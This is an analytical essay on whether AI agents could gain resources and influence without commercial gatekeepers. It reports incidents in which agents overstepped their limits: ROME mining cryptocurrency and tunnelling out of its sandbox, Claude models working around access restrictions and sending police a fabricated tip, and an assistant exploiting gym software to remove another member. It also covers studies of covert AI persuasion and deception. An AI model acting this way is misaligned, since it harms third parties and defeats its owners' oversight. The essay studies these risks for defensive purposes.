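An agent at work has little need to steal accounts, because its owner has usually given it access to some. An agent that writes software gets processors and a command line. One that runs errands gets a browser in which its user is logged in to email and online shops. The agent gets these resources through someone else's account, as it would by stealing one, but the owner lends the access knowingly.

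An agent misusing access it was given is harder to notice than a thief using a stolen credential. The owner may see the thief's login from an unfamiliar place and change the password, but the agent logs in from the usual place, when the owner expects it. A website can check that the account is valid but not what the owner asked the agent to do. The access also tends to be wider than the task requires. For example, an agent that needs one invoice from a mailbox can normally read the whole mailbox.

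### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an experimental agent model for programming and other long tasks, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. ROME could run commands, but only in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

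*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an AI agent's developers, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had started the commands that produced the traffic.

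The agent diverted some of its training processors to mining cryptocurrency, which slowed the training and raised its cost. In another instance, it opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. Firewalls usually block incoming connections from strangers but restrict outgoing ones less. In a reverse tunnel, the machine behind the firewall makes the connection, and the outside computer can then send commands back through it. The agent had not been told to mine or open a tunnel, and it needed neither to complete its work.

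Mining matters to the gatekeeping argument because it turns computing power into money without an employer or customer. The coins go to an address that anyone can generate on their own computer, and an agent could spend them on stolen access without a bank. The developers don't say how much ROME mined or who would have received the coins, but the sum was probably small compared with the cost of the processors, as it was for PurpleUrchin. They also don't say who controlled the computer at the other end of the tunnel. If the agent had rented it, the seller could have refused, but nothing in their account suggests a purchase.

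The developers call these acts "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools freely during reinforcement learning. An instrumental act is normally one that serves a further goal, as when an agent collects money because money helps with many tasks. The developers' evidence doesn't show that these acts served one. Mining would not have helped ROME pass a programming test, and the developers quote no reasoning in which it planned to use the coins. ROME may have reproduced commands from its training data, which included code from about a million GitHub repositories. An outside intruder is unlikely because the firewall's alerts matched the agent's own commands, but the developers' account doesn't include the logs others would need to check this.

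The team concluded that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". It then built training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing task that nudges the agent towards changing protected system files. The team trained the model on examples in which the agent completed the task safely.

### Claude's actions on real websites

ROME broke out of its sandbox, but many agents have permission to use the internet. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on what its Claude models had done with such access during tests and the company's own use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds:

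- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a token, which is a kind of credential.
- Claude used URL shorteners, free services that turn a long web address into a short one, to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for it.

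Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gave few details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July. The lack of detail makes this judgement hard for outsiders to check.

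According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases Anthropic describes at length arose in work unrelated to hacking, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. They are therefore better evidence about everyday agents than the July incidents, in which models were told to attack something.

Of these cases, the ones involving restricted data also came closest to including a commercial check. If an owner charges for data and an agent gets it without paying, the owner has tried and failed to act as a gatekeeper. A fee restricts access only if the website withholds the data until someone pays.

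### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police ask for information about homicides. At about 11:30 that night, the model made up an eyewitness account of a real killing and submitted it to the police through a form, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

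As that title indicates, the model was told not to make destructive submissions. But "destructive" most obviously means deleting or damaging something, so a model could follow the instruction literally and still send a false statement to detectives. In another case, Claude submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police complained that nobody had informed them for months. They also pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families, and said technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law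 enforcement.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. This fits the restricted data and the URL shorteners, but it doesn't explain the tip very well, because the police form was open and the model had chosen the task itself. The model seems to have treated a real murder inquiry as practice material, much as Mythos 5 treated real developers as characters in an exercise.

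The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring work. It also notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But customers give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and classifiers, programs that look for signs of misuse.

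### Why public forms are open

The police could hardly have kept the model out by restricting who may send a tip. The department launched the website to gather information on open homicide cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Witnesses may be frightened or want to stay anonymous, so a fee or an identity check would deter some of them, and one good tip can be worth the trouble of sorting through many useless ones. Other public bodies have similar reasons to accept submissions from anyone. Cities want residents to report broken street lights, and US federal agencies must usually invite public comment before adopting a regulation.

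With an open form, a spam filter or an official decides whether to take a message seriously only after it arrives. In Philadelphia the filter caught the tip, though it is unclear whether it did so because of the tip's content or for some unrelated reason. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective and taken up hours of work. CAPTCHAs would help somewhat, but not against every agent, as AISI's test showed.

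Flooding a public comment form with false messages is easy even without AI, but it doesn't give the sender control over the result. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted about 7.7 million of them with automated software. The student's comments opposed the repeal, which went ahead anyway.

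### The gym-booking assistant

In Anthropic's cases, the company both developed and owned the agent, whereas Andrew Bird was an ordinary user. Bird, who lives in Melbourne and works for a company that sells AI products, ran OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, with Claude as its model. Tidy (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in a pilates class* that Bird wanted to hand over the "chore" of competing for places.

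凤凰网's *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes an AI assistant that found a flaw in a gym's booking software within minutes and used it to reserve classes months before they opened. Its user, Bird, was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether there was any way to move up. The assistant removed the member in first place, which moved Bird up to third. He told it to put the person back, and it replied that it could not. At his request, it then wrote to the software provider to report the flaw.

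*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack. That label is too grand for an incident in which someone lost a place in a queue, and the public accounts rest largely on what Bird has said. But the sequence of events is believable, since finding a flaw in a small company's booking system is much easier than what agents did at Hugging Face. *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) notes that many small businesses have the same security gap.

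The gym was a seller, and it had already accepted Bird as a customer. Its remaining checks were its booking rules, which set when a class opened and who was next in line. The software should have refused a request from one member to cancel another's place, whether a person or an agent sent it.

Lawyers largely agree that only people and companies can bear legal responsibility. But the law doesn't settle whether the user, the software's developer, the AI company or the business with the weak system would have been liable if someone had suffered a serious loss.

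### What the owners had permitted

| | ROME | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bird's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner provided | Processors, tools and a sandbox | Computing power and web access | A Claude model and access to his gym bookings |
| What the owner asked for | Programming and similar tasks | Example tasks on random web pages, with no destructive submissions | A class booking, then advice on the waiting list |
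| What the agent did | Mined cryptocurrency and opened a tunnel | Sent police a false tip | Exploited a flaw and removed another member |
| Who noticed | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Anthropic, 72 days later | Bird, soon afterwards |
| Who else could have stopped it | The developers | The website's operator | The gym's software provider and Anthropic |
| Payment by the agent | None reported | None reported | None reported |

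ROME went furthest beyond its permission, because it crossed a technical boundary its developers had set. Haiku 4.5 stayed closest to its instructions. Anthropic had told it to act on pages that nobody had checked, and at least one form on them was bound to be sensitive. Bird had asked for a result without saying which methods were acceptable. His question about the waiting list also called only for an answer. A human assistant would probably have understood that he didn't want a stranger thrown out, but owners cannot yet count on an agent to understand this.

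The owners were best placed to prevent all of this, mostly by technical means. ROME's developers could have blocked every outgoing connection except to a short list of addresses. Anthropic could have used saved copies of web pages, where submitting a form has no effect. Bird could have required the assistant to ask before changing any booking. Such limits hold even when an agent misreads its instructions. They also make agents less useful, since approving every step can take a user as much effort as making the booking.

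Commercial gatekeepers had little chance to refuse. On the narrow count, coverage was zero in every case, unless ROME's tunnel led to a server the agent had rented. Firms do better on the wider count, because a cloud company's firewall caught ROME's traffic. But the firewall checked for unusual connections, so it would have missed an agent that misused the processors without contacting anyone outside.

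### Small acts and lasting power

These agents had very little power. Bird gained one place on a waiting list, the false tip went to spam, and nobody has shown that ROME earned any coins it could spend. Each agent also depended on an owner who could take back most of that power at any moment by withdrawing its access.

This objection is largely right about the cases themselves. To gain lasting power, an agent would have to keep something after its owner withdrew the access. ROME came closest, because coins and a tunnel can both outlast a training episode. But only someone with the key can use the coins, and a model normally starts each episode with no memory of the last one. The developers don't report that ROME saved a key, or anything else, for later use.

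The objection is weaker as a prediction, because the damage was small partly for reasons unrelated to the agents' restraint. Bird's assistant had access to a gym's bookings. The same behaviour would be far more harmful on a hospital's waiting list for surgery, and governments and firms can give agents much more authority than Bird did. The assistant also could not undo the removal, so Bird's power to switch it off did not restore the member's place.

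The number of agents that misuse their access also matters, but it affects harm and power differently. Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and misuse their access in one task out of 100,000. That would cause 1,000 incidents a day, enough to burden police forces and small businesses. But a thousand agents that each bend a rule for a different user don't become a powerful actor unless they have a common aim and some way to pool what they gain. OpenAI's agents had both in July, when hundreds of them shared credentials on a message board, so an owner who runs many agents has more to worry about than Bird did.

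As with attacks on open-source projects, the only known cases are those that somebody noticed. Bird seems to have learned about the removed member from the assistant itself, and an agent that disclosed less could have told him only that he had moved up. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip in its own test, even though it had the logs.

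## Persuading the public

Bird's assistant got what it wanted from badly protected software, but an agent can also try to persuade people to give it what it wants. It can post its message for free instead of buying advertisements as in Denton's example, but perhaps nobody will read it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, an idea taken from the political scientist John Zaller. People must first receive a message, and then they accept or reject it. An agent needs only skill with words to be convincing, but to be heard it needs people's attention, which others control and often sell.

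### What makes a model convincing

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the second step. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people nearly 12 points further than a control group. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

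A model's size mattered less than how its developer finished training it. Ten times as much computing power in the main training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points.

Models told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive. They moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. But many of the facts were wrong, and the instruction to use them reduced the share of accurate claims by the March version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to be a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

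A small model can also persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick, from at least a dozen possible replies, the one most likely to change the person's mind. With this second model, an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. The second model was harder to obtain, since the researchers built it with OpenAI's training service and 56,283 conversations with paid participants. An agent without money would probably have to use an ordinary model and a good prompt, which already achieves most of the effect.

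All these participants heard the argument because someone paid them to take part. The experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about whether people accept an argument once they hear it, but almost none about how an agent would get them to listen.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps together. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones, using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

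- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

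The researchers measured the change in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average, and here it was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations moves a person from the exact middle to just past 51% of the population, and a shift of 0.36 moves them past 64%.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
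|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Extra votes per thousand people | 10 (from 16 fewer to 37 more) | 210 (169 to 249) |

To measure votes, Velez and colleagues asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and counted neutral answers as votes against. The effect of hidden persuasion on votes could easily be zero. The open conversation clearly worked, but people answered immediately afterwards, and the researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later. If the effect faded as fast as in the British experiments, about 80 of the 210 votes would remain after a month.

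Hidden persuasion did poorly partly because 40% of the people in that group never encountered it. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had chosen that subject because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations.

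Lack of exposure doesn't explain everything. Being in the hidden group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from people who heard one, the effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open one. A chatbot that argued at greater length would be easier to notice, and people noticed even this one a little. They were slightly more likely than the control group to call it biased, and slightly less willing to go on using it.

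The experiment applies best to a model that already has an audience. A popular chatbot reaches people through its developer's service, so it doesn't need to advertise. At 10 votes per thousand, a chatbot with 10 million users in a country could shift 100,000 votes there, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true number could be zero. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election. They also point out that auditors could detect hidden persuasion by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions, because it has to appear somewhere in the answers.

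The chatbot's instructions were deliberately mild, and a model trained to persuade might do better. But few people have firm views on basic income, so they would probably be harder to persuade on a familiar partisan issue.

An agent that has to find its own audience is much worse off. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters by email and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, even though they offered money. For eight weeks, they paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. A campaign that did the same would spend up to $32 a person, or about $3,200 for each vote it gained.

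### The cost per voter

An agent would do better to talk with people openly. Chen and colleagues first compared chatbots with persuasive videos, including real campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 10,417 people. The two were about equally convincing. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 a month later. The chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human, so an agent may gain little from that lie.

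The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements from Meta, some of which offered $1 for a conversation, and worked out the price of a conversation on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They assumed that every hundred conversations would produce five lasting votes, so they put the cost of a vote at 20 times the cost of a conversation.

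| How the researchers found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. In the first row, nearly 99% of the money was spent on attention, so a model that cost nothing to run would lower the price of a vote only from $74 to $73. A more convincing model would help more, since it would win more votes per conversation, but each conversation would still cost money.

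Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per vote, which makes chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison depends heavily on their assumptions. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would lower the cost to about $7 per vote. For the chatbot, they assumed that the full effect would carry over.

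Chatbot conversations are also hard to buy in bulk. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes if all of them took part. On Meta, 8,253 people saw an ad offering $1, and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes and cost roughly $4 million. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and sees attention as the real difficulty.

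An agent that wants to buy attention on this scale needs an advertising account, a way to pay and a platform willing to run the advertisement. Since 2018, Meta has required political advertisers in the United States to confirm their identity and location. Denton's claim that an agent without money cannot act at a meaningful scale is more plausible here than for hacking.

Even so, an agent does not always have to buy attention. Somebody has to listen, but a social network or an editor may give the agent an audience for free. The agent could also take over an account that already has followers. In April 2013, hackers briefly controlled the Associated Press's Twitter account, which gave them free access to an audience the news agency had spent years building. They used it to report explosions at the White House. By a common estimate, the false report cut the value of US shares by $136 billion,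 though prices recovered within minutes.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

Propagandists had the same difficulty long before they had chatbots. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes an earlier Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to write and translate posts. OpenAI thought the campaign's impact depended mainly on the reach and coordination of its accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that relied on audiences schools and news outlets already had. People ran both campaigns, using ChatGPT as a tool.

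OpenAI named the Russian campaign "Dark Clark", after an invented person called Mia Clark. Under that name, operators in Russia ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that they hired researchers, paid their salaries and published more than 60 articles through the centre. The researchers apparently did honest work without knowing who employed them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. Some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

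In their most successful trick, they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report on it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

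OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on its six-point scale, the first time it had reported disrupting a campaign at that level. The scale measures how far a campaign gets into public discussion but doesn't measure how many minds it changes. Much of what OpenAI knows about the campaign comes from reports the operators wrote for their superiors, and in some of them the operators took credit for things they had not done.

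The Iranian campaign "Bogus Bylines" invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, to small and medium-sized publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. According to NPR, the British site Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. Another posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff.

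| What the campaigns used | Campaign | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in Latin America | Russian | The operators, who paid salaries |
| The centre's website | Russian | Probably the operators, a small sum |
| Emails to schools, and the events | Russian | The emails were probably free, and the schools bore the cost of the events |
| Coverage in Peruvian and Polish media | Russian | No payment reported |
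| Invented journalists and their articles | Iranian | No payment to outlets reported |
| Social media comments | Iranian | Probably nobody |
| The operators' own working time | Both | Probably a government or a client |
| ChatGPT, and services to hide the users' location | Both | Not reported, and free versions exist |

Paying salaries let the centre do real research and look respectable, but the school events got further and needed little more than an email account. An agent could send the emails itself. Copying the centre would be harder, because employees expect regular wages, which usually have to go through a bank or payment firm.

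Some free ways of reaching the public worked much better than others. The Iranian operators produced batches of comments in English and Persian that got few likes, views or replies. NPR reports that, across the campaigns, OpenAI found that false stories placed in established outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did. To place a story, the operators needed an editor's consent. Like a maintainer of open-source software, an editor can turn a stranger away but doesn't charge for saying yes. An editor who asked for a video call might have discovered that the journalists were invented.

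The Iranian case also shows that being convincing can help an operation be heard. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to produce a few years ago. Those outlets gave them readers they would otherwise have had to pay for.

Some payments may have gone unseen. NPR reports that the Iranian work looked like it came from a commercial firm hired by someone else. Lautman describes a Russian network called Politology that has paid local media to publish stories and paid for ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI found signs that Politology and Dark Clark were connected but could not confirm that the same organisation ran both.

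An agent that copied the Iranian method would need computing power, a mailbox, invented names and an editor's approval. If a sponsor supplied the computers, its coverage would be 0/4. The real operators depended on one seller, OpenAI, which banned their accounts. The ban counts in favour of gatekeeping, but it came more than a year after the first article. OpenAI already refused users in Russia, and the Russian operators got around this by hiding their location. Banned users can also switch to another model. Digital Watch reports that people linked to Chinese law enforcement continued related work with other tools after OpenAI's models refused to help.

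### From opinions to signatures

A change of opinion gives an agent no power unless somebody acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), a team that included AISI researchers, measured actions directly in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, collecting 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website, which required their name and email address.

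Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. At that rate, an agent begging for money would lose heavily if it had to pay Meta a few dollars per conversation.

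Facts changed opinions a great deal but were the least effective way to get signatures. An approach built on information raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, while one that let the model combine several techniques raised it by 23.7. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. However, with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, these comparisons can't rule out a fairly strong link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

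The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but they produced signatures mostly among people who already supported it. An agent that wants action may do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents. It would still have to find them. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main bottleneck is getting people to engage, and their own participants were paid to do so. Signing a petition is also easy and safe, so the results are little evidence of whether a conversation could get someone to break the law or risk their job.

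### Persuading a few people

An agent may not need to persuade the public. A company owner, a system administrator or a government minister can do more for it than thousands of petition signers, and it can often reach one with a free email. The cost per voter then hardly matters. If finding and writing to one official took a hundred times as much computing as a chatbot conversation, it would cost about $5 at Chen and colleagues' prices.

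There is some evidence that this could work. The Peruvian schools followed what looked like an official instruction, so they didn't have to be persuaded of anything. This is social engineering, which depends more on a false identity than on a good argument. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on AISI's studies of nearly 100,000 people, reports that AI systems outdid humans at deception. It also reports that some people sought more of an AI companion's company over time while enjoying it less. If one well-placed person kept returning to an agent in this way, the agent would have their attention every day without paying for it.

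Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, is a real example of an insider whom a chatbot moved to act. While testing the company's chatbot LaMDA in 2022, he became convinced that it was sentient. He published their conversations and invited a lawyer to speak with it. LaMDA reached him without advertising because talking to it was part of his job. Nothing suggests that it planned any of this, and it remained under Google's control after the company suspended and then fired him.

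The experiments are a poor guide to how easily people in powerful positions can be persuaded. Their participants were ordinary adults with little at stake, whereas a minister has advisers and an administrator may have had training in spotting fraud. Velez and colleagues note that the attitudes of the most politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to change. People with power over something probably have firmer views about it than most.

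Much also depends on whether the agent needs just anyone in a group or particular people. Suppose ten employees each have a 5% chance of agreeing to a harmful request, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If an agent has a 5% chance of deceiving each employee, and three particular employees must all independently approve an action, its chance of success is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Requiring a second or third approval for dangerous actions is therefore a strong defence, and an organisation can adopt it without help from any bank or platform. The defence would be weaker if the agent used the same false document to deceive all three, because their decisions would no longer be independent. But employees can also warn one another, as a GitHub user did when AISI's agent tried to get its code accepted.

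## Where an agent still needs a seller or a bank

An agent can email an official for almost nothing, but it needs computing power to write the email. Without a sponsor, it must steal that power or earn the money to pay for it. In 2026 several people and companies let agents try to earn money on the open internet, and most of those that disclosed their earnings had made nothing.

### The iLands agents

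iLands is a platform where people create agents and pay for the computing they use, hoping that the agents will earn more than they cost. The agents look for work mostly by emailing strangers. In August and September 2026 journalists, lawyers and academics received a flood of these emails. Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, got more than a dozen in three days, offering to do his research for about $25, according to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports that Jeff Sebo, an academic who works on AI consciousness, received about 40 in a week.

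*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an email in which one agent, Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. Its listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. One outlet had bounced its pitch, and it had not pitched to another because that one barred AI-written work. Yet in August iLands boasted that more than 700 of its agents had accounts on the social network X, as Tangermann also reports.

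An account on X is free, and the company loses little by granting one more, but an agent earns income only if someone decides its work is worth paying for. The 700 accounts are weak evidence that agents can sign up unaided, though, because the agents' owners may have opened the accounts and connected the agents to them. *Pour one out for the jobless AI agents* (Cox, 2026) reports that another agent asked for $300 to write about its failure to open an account on Reddit, Bluesky or Mastodon. A third wanted $600 for the story of how it had worked as a reporter for 78 days and made $0.

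Most of this failure seems to come from a lack of demand. The agents offered to check an article's facts for $20, describe street-view images, or explain what an AI agent is. Tangermann points out that an editor who wanted AI-written articles could get them free from ChatGPT. Businesses pay a great deal for AI work, but they choose the task and buy from a company they know. A stranger's agent competes with the same models, which are available for less. None of the reports mentions a willing customer whose payment a bank or card company refused.

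The emails are a biased sample because an agent with plenty of customers has less reason to beg. Some iLands agents may have earned money without telling any journalist.

A payment check did matter once the agents failed to earn, because iLands sells them their computing and an agent stops working when its budget runs out. Cox reports that the company's founder, Kaixin Tang, brought some of these agents back online when a journalist asked about the agents. The seller could therefore switch off an agent that had no money or choose to run it anyway.

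### Seven agents with bank accounts

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that separates access to payments from demand more clearly, because the agents had that access from the start. Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models a computer, an email address, a bank account holding $300 and an account at the payment firm Stripe. Each agent had 72 hours to make as much money as it could.

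Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 real visitors. Nobody bought anything, and the only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents spent about $360 from their accounts, and running the models cost another $2,800, or $400 per agent. One agent sold code reviews starting at $49, so it would have needed nine sales at that price in three days to cover an average agent's computing.

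Eleven visitors are too few to show whether the products were any good. A shop that sells to 5% of its visitors would have a 57% chance of selling nothing to 11 people. The agents mostly failed at the earlier step of getting anyone's attention. Getting attention also accounts for most of the cost of reaching voters.

Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold and receive money without a bank, but the agent still needs someone to pay it. Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces an email from an agent that had a rented server, a crypto wallet containing $4.75, and 24 hours to bring the balance to $10. Its rules didn't allow it to use its operator's identity or get around identity checks. It still needed someone to send it the remaining $5.25.

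### Cass and the mug shop

According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass even more of what a small business needs: email, social media accounts and a payment card. They built Cass with OpenClaw, the program that Andrew Bird used for his gym bookings, and let it run for about two weeks.

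Cass could do some things well. When told to report a pothole in London, it found the right address and sent a complaint. It then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with her real name. It also designed a mug with a programming joke on it and opened an online shop without being told how.

Buying proved harder. When Fry's team asked for 50 paperclips, Cass found a bargain but could not get past the anti-bot checks, and the attempt cost more than $100 in computing. The card had come from a real person who had presumably passed the bank's checks, so the obstacle was the anti-bot checks. These can stop an agent that has money and permission to spend it.

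The team then told Cass they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor about the deadline, pitched the mug to the Science Museum and posted on social media, but sold none. As with iLands, the agent had a shop and could reach people, but they did not want the product enough to buy it. A person with an unknown shop would also find it hard to sell a novelty mug overnight.

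Cass gave away far more than it earned. The team introduced it to a man called George, who was really Fry writing from another phone number, and told it not to share anything sensitive with him. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to disappear and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass sent him its usernames, passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials of this kind in July. An agent that cannot earn anything may still give other agents free access at its owner's expense.

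### What an agent usually has to buy

An agent needs income most for inputs it cannot copy, borrow or find on a free service. Five of these are especially hard to get without a seller.

| Input | Who can refuse | Possible route without a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| New processors in quantity | Chip makers, cloud companies and lenders | Using processors that others already own |
| Electricity | Power companies | Running on machines whose owners pay the bill |
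| Laboratory supplies | Specialist suppliers | Persuading someone who works in a laboratory |
| Weapons | Licensed dealers and governments | Influencing people who already have them |
| Hired labour | Workers, job sites and payment firms | Persuading people to help for nothing |

An agent can keep running on stolen computing power, but stealing it doesn't create new processors. The chips alone for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s would cost roughly $2.5 billion to $4 billion. The cluster would draw about 150 megawatts, as much as some 120,000 American homes. Two million hijacked television boxes would provide only as much computing power as about 40 of these chips. The chip maker, the power company and probably a bank or investor would learn a good deal about anyone who ordered the cluster.

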